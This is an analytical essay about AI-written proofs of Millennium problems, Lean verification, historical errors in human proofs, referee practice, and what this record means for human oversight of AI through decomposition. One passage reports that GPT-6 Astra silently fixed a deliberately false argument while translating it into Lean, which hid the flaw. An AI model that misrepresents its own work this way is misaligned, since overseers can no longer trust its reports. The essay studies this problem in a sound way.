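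## Proofs written by AI models: Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had written, along with a Lean proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether the speed of a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents reached the solution in about 88 hours, and that another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify the Lean version. The company said it did not intend to claim the prize.

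OpenAI released the 166-page paper without waiting for referees. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side". Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the result but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans."

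### Whether the theorem is the one people wanted

Clay's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows four answers. Statements A and B say that smooth flows always stay smooth. Statements C and D, which allow an external force to act on the fluid, say that some flow breaks down. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D by constructing a smooth force that drives a fluid, initially at rest, into a vortex that grows thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite.

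Most specialists had been thinking about a fluid with no external force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who considers Clay's problem settled but the main problem still open. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the breakdown disappears when the force is removed, so the method cannot solve the problem without a force. Howlett calls the force a loophole. That seems a little harsh, since Fefferman included it in the official text and Diego Córdoba, who has worked on such forces for years, considers it natural. Lean could not have settled this disagreement, because it is about which question is worth asking.

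Someone also had to translate Clay's wording into Lean, and a wrong choice in the translation could make the formal problem easier or harder than the real one. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a separate formal version of the four statements, records some of the choices involved. For example, Clay's equation applies from time zero onwards, so the rate of change at time zero has to be one-sided.

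OpenAI's later work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, led to a sharper dispute about what a theorem means. In October the company announced a proof that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another Millennium problem. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The committee later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which Clay's description of the problem explicitly rules out unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. Woit is a hostile critic, but a specialist can test his objection by comparing the formal theorem with Clay's text. If he is right, the theorem Lean verified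 is still correct, but OpenAI has overstated what it means.

### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

The Lean proof for Navier–Stokes also differs from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found differences in both the intermediate results and the arguments for them.

They illustrate the problem with a school-level example, the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for it, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked the model to translate that argument into Lean. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). It had repaired the argument without saying so, as human readers often do. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original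 argument was sound. A test that checks only whether Lean accepts a proof of the theorem does not reward a model for preserving the original argument's mistakes.

One difference they found in OpenAI's work is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a periodic function of two variables with average zero, and N is differentiation in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). The paper claims that m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control m derivatives of the solution φ. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires m + 5 derivatives of F.

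The numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Solving for φ divides each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which can be as small as about 1/|k|, so a wave can grow by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by a further factor of |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so the terms in the mth derivatives of φ shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|³. Their sum over all pairs k is finite, as the paper's argument requires. The Lean proof assumes one more derivative, so its terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴.

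A reader can confirm the paper's version by hand. The only delicate point is how small the divisor can be. The divisor equals (k₂ − k₁) + k₁√2, and multiplying it by (k₂ − k₁) − k₁√2 gives the integer (k₂ − k₁)² − 2k₁². Because √2 is irrational, this integer is zero only when k₁ and k₂ are both zero, so otherwise its absolute value is at least 1. The second factor is at most a fixed multiple of |k| in absolute value, so the divisor is at least a fixed multiple of 1/|k| in absolute value. In this case the discrepancy doesn't reveal a mistake in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it does.

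Their other main example comes from a proof that two solutions of the same equations must coincide. The paper bounds the effect of the pressure in terms of the size of the difference between the two velocities near a given region. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space. The extra term appears because the Lean proof replaces a textbook theorem cited in the paper with an easier fact and an inequality that requires an extra derivative. Neither bound obviously implies the other.

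A reader who gets stuck on a lemma in the paper may find a different lemma in the Lean code. If a later author quotes Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives, that claim rests on the written argument, even though the main theorem has a Lean proof. Hales and his team also formalised a different proof from the one they had published, but they rewrote it deliberately and said so. OpenAI's repository describes its code as formalising the paper's "results", which is fair for the main theorem but misleading for lemmas like Lemma 8.6.

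Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy. OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. If OpenAI and Hansen are both right, the theorem has one machine-checked proof and another, in ordinary mathematics, that a referee still needs to check.

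The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to each lemma and asked it to look for discrepancies, it described them in just over three minutes. The prompts said that the team suspected a mistranslation, so the model's answer is weak evidence by itself, but it included page and line numbers that a person could look up. This suggests that comparing a paper with its formal version needn't always be slow. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem of deciding whether a program ever stops. Their claim is about every possible text, so people can still compare one paper with one set of files.

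Specialists were also slow to work out what kind of proof the paper contains. Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a technique that combines infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equation, according to Quanta Magazine. In September, Howlett reported that OpenAI had finished their programme. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese report on coverage in Scientific American, several experts thought by mid-October that the proof did not follow Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's route and that OpenAI had apparently not fully understood it when it was released.

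### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They cover hundreds of problems and include advances on three of the five remaining Millennium problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. OpenAI warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that some might contain errors.

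The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument and a construction, and the other two used that construction. Infobae (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. That makes 17 faulty or unclear manuscripts out of 722, or about 2%. This is a minimum, because nobody had read most of the 722.

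The sign error spread like the wrong multiplier of M₂₂, which group theorists used for years. The reasoning in each of the two dependent manuscripts could have been correct given the borrowed construction, so checking only their own steps might not have exposed the problem. This time the author knew which papers depended on the mistake and could withdraw all three at once. Once other mathematicians build on these manuscripts, tracing everything that depends on an error will be harder.

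The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's repository lists Lean proofs for 300 of the 719 remaining main results, or about 42%. Even a Lean proof of the main result need not confirm the manuscript's argument, as the Navier–Stokes case shows. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This is sensible because readers could then have started with theorems they had good reason to believe.

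Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. He had to spend time deciding which theorems mattered before he considered whether they were true. Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, objected that releasing so many unverified proofs leaves researchers to check them unpaid. In September, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that AI companies disclose which problems they attempted, the model used and the computing cost. A list of attempts would at least let outsiders see how often the models fail.

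### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note with about 17 million lines of Lean, but there was no paper to referee. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to other complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every other zero has real part 1/2. This would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. Alpöge said his method also proves the generalised hypothesis, on which many other results in number theory depend.

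Alpöge decided not to publish a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages because nobody could read it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes his outline. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a method from calculus that fails for whole numbers. In his note, Alpöge describes a series of transformations that replaces this method, and he credits Claude with working out how many are needed. He admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude supplied and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He referred readers to the code rather than vouching for the proof himself, as an author normally would.

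HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the checks on Alpöge's files, describing the work of Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT.

| Question | How people checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do all 175,187 files compile? | Sutherland compiled every file | No errors |
| Do other checkers accept the proof? | Sutherland ran nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean | All three accepted it |
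| Does it assume anything unproved? | Sutherland listed its axioms | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Is the theorem the Riemann hypothesis? | Sutherland compared it with the statement in Mathlib | They match |
| Why is the theorem true? | Alpöge has promised to write an explanation | Nobody yet understands the proof |

A day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its library, issued a joint statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". They ran Lean's official kernel and several other checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that hidden code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and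 con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

These precautions go well beyond the ones that failed in July, when Lean's kernel and an outdated checker accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Several more programs would now have to accept a similar false proof, including two whose designers have proved them sound. The Lean organisations have an interest in Lean's reputation, but others need not rely on their word because they can repeat Sutherland's run of nanoda, which took less than half an hour.

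The human part of the check was short. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe that statement as part of their project in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement has to exclude 1. Readers also need to know that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. Loeffler and Stoll's project gives good evidence that it does, because the project also used its theory of zeta and related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Sutherland also tested whether the new theorem could be used to prove statements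 known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the verdict on the code as close to a confirmation as anyone can offer for now. But on the day of the announcement the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. Alpöge has released nothing that a journal could review in the usual way, so the delay in acceptance is weak evidence about whether the theorem is true.

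At about the same time, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another claimed proof of the generalised hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher there who says he spent twelve years on it and used no AI. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* notes that it has no Lean version, so it is too early to know whether it holds up. Mathematicians can't follow Alpöge's argument, despite strong evidence that it is correct, but they can try to read Masullo's.

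### A counterexample that needs no referee

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is much easier to check than the proofs about Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the conjecture in 1939. It is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, describes how the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first.

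For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and sending (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. To refute the conjecture, one can write down a polynomial map and two different points that it sends to the same place. No map can undo it, because the inverse would have to send one point to two places. A checker differentiates the polynomials, confirms that the determinant simplifies to a nonzero constant, and substitutes the two points. The algebra may be long, but any computer algebra program can do it, and the checker doesn't need to know how the author found the polynomials.

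Several mathematicians have published faulty proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, so checking a claimed proof is much less reliable than checking an explicit counterexample. But such a short calculation is possible only for some problems. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros, so no finite list of examples could prove it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a counterexample to the claim that smooth flows always stay smooth, but nobody can check it by substituting a few numbers. The proof has to control the fluid's speed and the force at every moment up to the breakdown, so it needs pages of estimates like the one in Lemma 8.6.

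## What the cases have in common and how referees read proofs

We won't know for years how errors in the new AI-written manuscripts are found, but the record of errors in older proofs is already long enough to compare cases.

| Argument | Time to discovery | Where the flaw lay | Who found it and how | Was the result true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, four colours (1879) | 11 years | Two valid interchanges that do not combine | Heawood, with a map that defeats the method | Yes, by a new proof in 1976 |
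| Roby, divided powers (1965) | Almost 60 years | A formula misquoted from earlier work | A team formalising the theory | Yes |
| Burgoyne and Fong, multiplier of M₂₂ (1966) | 13 years | A calculation that others cited | Mazet, who showed the order is 12 | No |
| Appel and Haken, hand-checked cases (1976) | 5 years | The discharging procedure | Schmidt, rechecking 40% for a thesis | Yes, after a repair |
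| Mason, quasithin groups (about 1980) | About 9 years | Missing subcases | Specialists who had the typescript | Yes, by a new proof in 2004 |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky, groupoids (1991) | 7 years, then 22 more to locate the step | A false sentence in a lemma | Simpson, who argued that the conclusion was false | No |
| Voevodsky, motivic lemma (1993) | 6 or 7 years | Probably an unmet condition of a cited theorem | Voevodsky and Deligne, going through every step for lectures | No, but a weaker lemma was enough |
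| Hsiang, Kepler conjecture (1993) | About a year | False steps and missing arguments | Hales, with counterexamples to steps | Yes, by a different proof |
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem (1993) | 2 months after refereeing began | An unjustified bound | Katz and Illusie, questioning each line | Yes, by a new argument |
| Hales and Ferguson, Kepler conjecture (1998) | Up to 11 years | A condition not rechecked after a change | Hales's team, preparing a formal proof | Yes, after a repair |
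| Goldston and Yıldırım, prime gaps (2003) | Weeks | A sketched lemma that fails in high dimensions | Granville and Soundararajan, who used it to prove too much | Yes, by a corrected proof |
| Clausen and Scholze, liquid vector spaces (2019) | About 2 years | A minimum that need not exist | Commelin's team, writing a formal proof | Yes, after a repair |

In at least six of the twelve, the flaw was in how parts of the argument fit together (Kempe, and later Hales and Ferguson), in something the argument borrowed (Roby, Voevodsky, and the group theorists who used the multiplier of M₂₂), or in the list of cases (Mason).

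Incomplete lists are common elsewhere in mathematics. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay by Gwern, quotes several examples from the geometer Branko Grünbaum. In one, a mathematician in 1895 counted 228 types of arrangement of 12 points and 12 lines with three of the points on every line and three of the lines through every point. In 1990 another mathematician found that there are 229. Each of the 228 could have passed an individual check even though the list was incomplete.

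The table gives less support to Granville's experience that errors usually surface when somebody applies a result. That clearly happened only with the prime gaps. In six cases somebody found the flaw by working through the argument, three times as a reader and three times while writing or preparing a formal proof. Several of these people had unusual reasons to be thorough, such as a thesis to write or a lecture course to give.

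Errors in longer proofs did not take longer to find. Referees found the gap in Wiles's 200 pages in two months, while the false sentence in Kapranov and Voevodsky's eighteen pages went unidentified for 29 years. A flawed proof also does not reliably mean that the theorem is false. Nine of the twelve results were true, and of the three false ones, only the groupoid theorem was the main claim of its paper. However, famous cases are a selected sample, and this pattern looks weaker in ordinary papers.

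### Whether anyone had checked the faulty steps

Appel, Haken and their helpers checked their listed cases by hand and got some wrong. Katz heard Wiles lecture on the faulty argument and did not catch the error. For most of the other proofs, nobody has recorded whether a referee read the bad step before publication. An error in a step that no referee read does not show that step-by-step checking failed, so the errors are weaker evidence against it than their number suggests.

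Referees sometimes skip the proofs altogether. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport recalls that he and a co-author submitted a paper with very long, detailed proofs, which an editor agreed to publish as an online appendix. None of the first reviewers had read the proofs, so the editor had to find another referee who would.

Surveys suggest that this is an extreme case of a normal habit. Many of the editors in the studies by Greiffenhagen and by Geist and colleagues did not insist that referees check every detail. Readers of published papers check even less. In *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs*, Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. Most said they commonly read published proofs for insight, not to check them, and took the reputation of the author and the journal into account. Their answers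 about refereeing were substantially different, so having many readers is not equivalent to having many extra referees. These are also self-reports, and mathematicians may remember being more careful than they were.

Referees skip steps partly because a single step can take a long time to check. Davies recalls that a student asked him to justify his use of Mercer's theorem, a classical result about integral equations. The original theorem covers functions on an interval, and Davies was using it in a more general setting. He looked through half a dozen books and found no version that was general enough. It was obvious to him that the restriction to an interval was unnecessary, but writing out the proof took four pages. A referee would have been right either to accept the step on instinct or to mark it as a gap.

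Mathematicians can also read a disputed step closely and still disagree about it. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, claiming to prove the abc conjecture, a central problem in number theory. Bordg (2021), in *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?*, cites Ivan Fesenko's estimate that others had spent more than 30 researcher-years verifying the proof. Scholze and Jakob Stix believe they have found the flaw, in the proof of one corollary, while some of Mochizuki's colleagues are convinced that his proof is right. A journal has since published the papers, but most mathematicians do not accept the proof. The meaning of the disputed step depends on definitions spread over hundreds of pages, so checking it is not the kind of small, easy judgment that decomposed checking requires.

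### Experiments on short proofs

Researchers in mathematics education have watched mathematicians check arguments short enough to read in a few minutes. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed eight mathematicians as they judged purported proofs and then interviewed them about their reasoning. The mathematicians followed the logic line by line, but when a step was unclear, some built a small proof of it, some reasoned informally, and some tried examples. They also read an argument differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written it.

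Trying examples is a sensible way to find a false step, but it is weak evidence that a step is true, since even Kempe's method works on small maps. Eight people are too few to show how common the habit is.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they read short arguments and decided whether each was valid. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features, such as the formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, apparently to work out the unstated reason why one line follows from another, as a local check should. Even so, the mathematicians did not all agree on which arguments were valid.

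With only 12 readers, such disagreement might come from a few careless ones. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, therefore asked 109 research mathematicians about one argument from first-year calculus. The theorem is that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant, for positive x. The usual rule for powers,

∫ xᵏ dx = xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) + c,

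doesn't apply to 1/x, because k is then −1 and the rule would divide by zero. The argument changes the constant so that the right-hand side becomes (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) plus a constant, and then lets k approach −1. This expression does approach ln x. For example, when x is 2 and k is −0.99 it equals about 0.6956, while ln 2 is about 0.6931.

The argument's weak point is that it treats a limit of integrals as the integral of the limit, which is not always valid, without justifying the step. About a quarter of the mathematicians judged the argument valid and the rest invalid, so two chosen at random would have disagreed nearly four times in ten. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Those who rejected it were more confident, but most of those who had accepted it did not change their minds when they heard an objection that others had raised.

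The theorem is true, and a standard result about limits supplies the missing reason. Most of the people who accepted the argument after hearing the objection presumably understood the objection and thought that the author could leave the reason out. The disagreement was about how large a gap a proof may contain, not about whether the mathematics was right, so these verdicts do not show that experts misjudge a quarter of all steps. A scheme that collects verdicts on single steps would have to settle in advance how large a gap is acceptable, as the organisers of the First Proof trial tried to do with their rule about corrections that need no review.

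None of these experiments measured how often experts miss a false step in a long research proof. The arguments were short, the readers knew that someone might have planted a mistake, and no reader could rely on a famous author's reputation. Real refereeing differs in all three respects, mostly in ways that make mistakes easier to miss.

### Estimates of how many papers contain errors

Guesses about the error rate differ widely. According to Gwern's essay, Ralph Boas, a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, said that most new results in the papers reviewed there were true but that the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". The essay also mentions a mathematician who put the share of seriously flawed papers at around 1%, but neither figure comes from a count.

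*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues from many such anecdotes that mathematicians' proofs are often wrong while their results are usually right. In one, the publishers of David Hilbert's collected papers hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct the mistakes, and she worked on them for three years. As Gian-Carlo Rota told it, she could repair every paper without a major change to the theorems, except for a late attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis. But few authors have been as good as Hilbert, and the essay calls its own evidence anecdotal. Bordg concludes that peer review is in crisis while mathematics is healthy, but he too argues from notable cases and gives no error rate.

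Published corrections are easier to count. Joseph Grcar counted them for the mathematical literature in 2013, but he noted that authors report few of their errors this way. A correction needs someone to find the error, tell the author and get the journal to act. In *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing*, Stoimenow (2012) describes finding an error in a monograph, working out a partial repair, and sending an eight-page note to the managing editor. A few months later one of the authors replied that Stoimenow might not understand the details, and sent a revised proof that corrected only a few typing errors. Nobody answered his question about an erratum. This is one side of a dispute, but it shows why a count of corrections gives only a lower limit on the number of errors.

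The most commonly quoted error rate, one third, comes from one person's reviews. George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, says that Bergman was one of the few reviewers who read the papers carefully. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews reported a serious error, meaning an incorrect statement that the author had believed and could not easily fix. In 11 of those 28, a result was wrong as well as a proof.

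The 84 papers were not a random sample, since nearly all were about ring theory, Bergman's own field. Even if they had been, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 24% and 44%. Lamport also had to decide from the reviews which errors were serious. He counted 17 errors among the first 51 reviews on two occasions, about 25 years apart, and takes some comfort from the agreement. It is only partly reassuring, because he could not decide about one review and classed it as free of error to make the second count match the first.

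The figure also became more alarming as people repeated it. Scientific American's *Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs* reported Lamport's claim that a third of the papers contained a false theorem. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologised for saying this in talks and explained that the third includes papers with a wrong proof of a true theorem. Eleven of the 84 papers, or 13%, had an incorrect result.

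Bergman's reviews are still the best evidence on ordinary papers, because one person read a fairly large number of them with equal care. They suggest that referees miss many errors that a determined specialist can find. They also suggest that false results are more common than the famous cases imply, since 39% of the faulty papers contained one. In the first batch of 51 reviews, two of the eight papers with false results were wrong because they relied on other papers in the same batch. A reader who checked only how those two used the cited results could have missed the problem.

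Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an AI system over more than 65,000 papers from a preprint archive and reports error rates between 3.6% and 13.6%, depending on the field. The figures in its abstract and conclusion differ. The abstract describes 37,000 papers and gives a rate of 6.5% for geometric topology, while the conclusion gives 3.6% for a partial sample. For category theory, the abstract reports no errors in 93 papers, while the conclusion reports a 6.1% error rate in 3,720.

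A program may flag a paper that is correct. In numerical analysis, it flagged 9.6% of papers. If it catches half of the faulty papers and wrongly flags 9% of the sound ones, only about 1.5% of the papers would be faulty. If it catches 30% of the faulty papers and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, about 30% would be. These detection rates are invented, but without real ones we can infer little from the 9.6% about how many papers contain errors.

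Formalisation gives firmer numbers on a much smaller scale. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how people translated 50 theorem statements into Lean, reviewed the translations, and had AI models look for mistakes. For 7 of the 50 papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. Lamport's example of an omission that mathematicians regard as trivial is failing to say that a set must be nonempty.

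Seven in 50 is 14%, and with so few papers the plausible range is about 7% to 26%. This rate covers only the theorem statements, not their proofs. By 2 October 2026, AI systems had written formal proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, so if the formal translations are right, at least 80% of the theorems are true once their wording is corrected. These proofs do not confirm the arguments in the *Annals*, because an AI system can prove a theorem by a different route, as with Navier–Stokes.

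The AI models in that project also found mistakes in 11 of the 50 Lean statements (22%), after careful people had written and reviewed them. This may be the project's most useful number, because it shows that people make mistakes even in comparing a statement with its translation, which is a small, well-defined judgment with both texts in view. A public collection of formalised conjectures shows that the difficulty is general. It holds 3,604 statements, and its maintainers have merged 511 corrections to faulty translations.

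Faulty translations also make it risky to estimate error rates in mathematics from large formalisation projects. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues report that Lean users quickly disputed this claim, and that one user who looked through material from one of the books found a fatal error in every part they examined. A count of the textbook theorems that "failed" in such a library would mostly reflect errors in the translation.

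### Lamport's structured proofs

Lamport proposes to reduce these errors by changing how people write proofs. He argues that mathematicians still use the prose style of the seventeenth century, in which a reader often cannot tell whether a sentence states something new or justifies the sentence before it. In a structured proof, the author breaks the argument into numbered steps, and each step has its own short proof that names every fact it uses. If a step is not obvious, its proof becomes another list of steps one level down. Of the practices in ordinary mathematics, this comes closest to having people deliberately check an argument in separate pieces.

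His main example is the theorem in Michael Spivak's calculus textbook that if the derivative of f is positive throughout an interval I, then f is increasing on I. The structured proof goes roughly as follows.

1. It is enough to take any a and b in I with a < b and prove that f(b) > f(a). *Reason: the definition of "increasing".*
2. For some x between a and b, f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a).
   - 2.1. f is differentiable from a to b. *Reason: a and b are in I.*
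   - 2.2. f is continuous from a to b. *Reason: 2.1, since differentiable functions are continuous.*
   - 2.3. Step 2 follows. *Reason: 2.1, 2.2, a < b and the mean value theorem.*
3. f′(x) > 0. *Reason: the assumption about f.*
4. (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) > 0. *Reason: 2 and 3.*
5. The theorem follows. *Reason: b − a is positive, so 4 gives f(b) > f(a), which is enough by 1.*

Spivak's proof has four sentences and begins by choosing two points in the interval. Lamport points out that this isn't always possible, because the book allows an interval to be a single point. Spivak also never says why proving something about a and b proves the theorem. A mathematician fills this in without noticing, but a beginner may not. In the structured form, the author has to write step 1, because the last step must be the claim and must cite whatever it follows from. The structured form also shows that step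 2.2 needs continuity, which Spivak doesn't mention.

The format has rules for the logic of a proof as well as its layout. For example, the proof of step 3.3.4 may cite steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, but not step 2.4.1, because the author may have proved step 2.4.1 under a temporary assumption that no longer holds. When a proof splits into cases, its last step must show that the cases cover every possibility. This makes someone responsible for how the parts fit together, which is where many of the flaws in the table lay.

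A structured proof could have exposed the error in Kempe's last case if it had given the colourings different names. If the starting colouring is K₀ and the colouring after the first interchange is K₁, a reader can compare the labels and see that the second interchange takes place in K₁ but relies on a fact proved only for K₀. An author who wrote "the colouring" for both could still produce a tidy structured proof with the same gap.

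Lamport similarly concedes that his own method makes finding errors possible but not inevitable. He reports that he discovered a mistake in a well-known topology textbook's proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem only by writing the proof out in this way. The theorem says that if each of two sets can be paired off with part of the other, then the two sets can be paired off exactly. A mathematician later wrote to Lamport that he had tried the same thing and failed to find the error. Lamport asked to see the attempt. After hours of work, the mathematician found the mistake while typing up the attempt to send.

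This evidence is encouraging but slight. Lamport has used structured proofs for almost everything he has published since 1991, mostly about algorithms for several processors working at once, where proofs are shallow but have many details. He does not compare the errors in structured proofs with those in prose proofs, and nobody seems to have run a trial in which referees read the same argument in both forms. The referee who finally read his long appendix liked the format and thought it might be the only way to present long proofs that are both detailed and readable. An earlier referee of the same paper had called the style of the proofs very tedious and said the proofs did not clearly separate routine steps from surprising ones, though by Lamport's account none of the first reviewers had read the proofs.

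Mathematicians at Lamport's lectures objected that structured proofs are too complicated, that they do not explain why a proof works, and that a proof should be great literature. Lamport calls these objections essentially emotional. That seems unfair to the complaint about explanation, because most readers of published proofs say they want insight, and a list of justified steps can hide the main idea. Lamport suggests putting a short sketch before the steps at any level. This is a good answer, but it gives the author still more to write. Even before Lamport expanded step 2, Spivak's four sentences took up about 40% more space in structured form.

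Some mathematicians also doubt that small gaps matter much. The Aperiodical's *Leslie Lamport thinks your proofs are bad* (2017) contrasts his view with the idea that a good theorem has "structural stability", so that someone who really understands the proof need not worry about a local gap. Aschbacher's argument about the classification of finite simple groups is similar. But The Aperiodical also notes that mathematicians whose proofs were wrong often believed they understood the structure too.

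Structured proofs take the author extra work, but mostly benefit readers and anyone who later relies on the result. Journals do not require them, and referees who plan to read selectively have little reason to ask for them. In a note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport recalls that mathematicians listened to his 2011 lecture more calmly than to one he had given twenty years earlier, but were still not ready to try the method. He expected then that machine-checked proofs would not be as easy to write as careful informal ones for decades. Now that AI systems can write Lean proofs in days, a mathematician who wants every step checked has less reason to write a structured proof by hand.

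## What the record implies for human oversight of AI by decomposition

Lean cannot check whether an AI system's business plan is sound or its summary of the medical evidence is fair, because nobody can state those questions in a formal language. Researchers who want to oversee such work by decomposition use people in place of Lean's kernel, with each person judging one small piece. How much the mathematical record counts against their proposals depends on what they ask people to do.

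### Amplification and debate

Factored cognition is the idea that a group of people can do complex intellectual work even if each person sees only a small part of it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a training method called iterated amplification on this idea. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, giving each one to a copy of an AI model, and combining the answers. The model then learns to predict these combined answers. This makes it slightly more capable, so the person can use copies of the improved model to answer slightly harder questions. If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of that person.

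Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. It worked with tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting, and they say the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. Because the model learns each answer and then uses it in answering later questions, a wrong answer could also spread, much as the wrong multiplier of M₂₂ spread through group theory.

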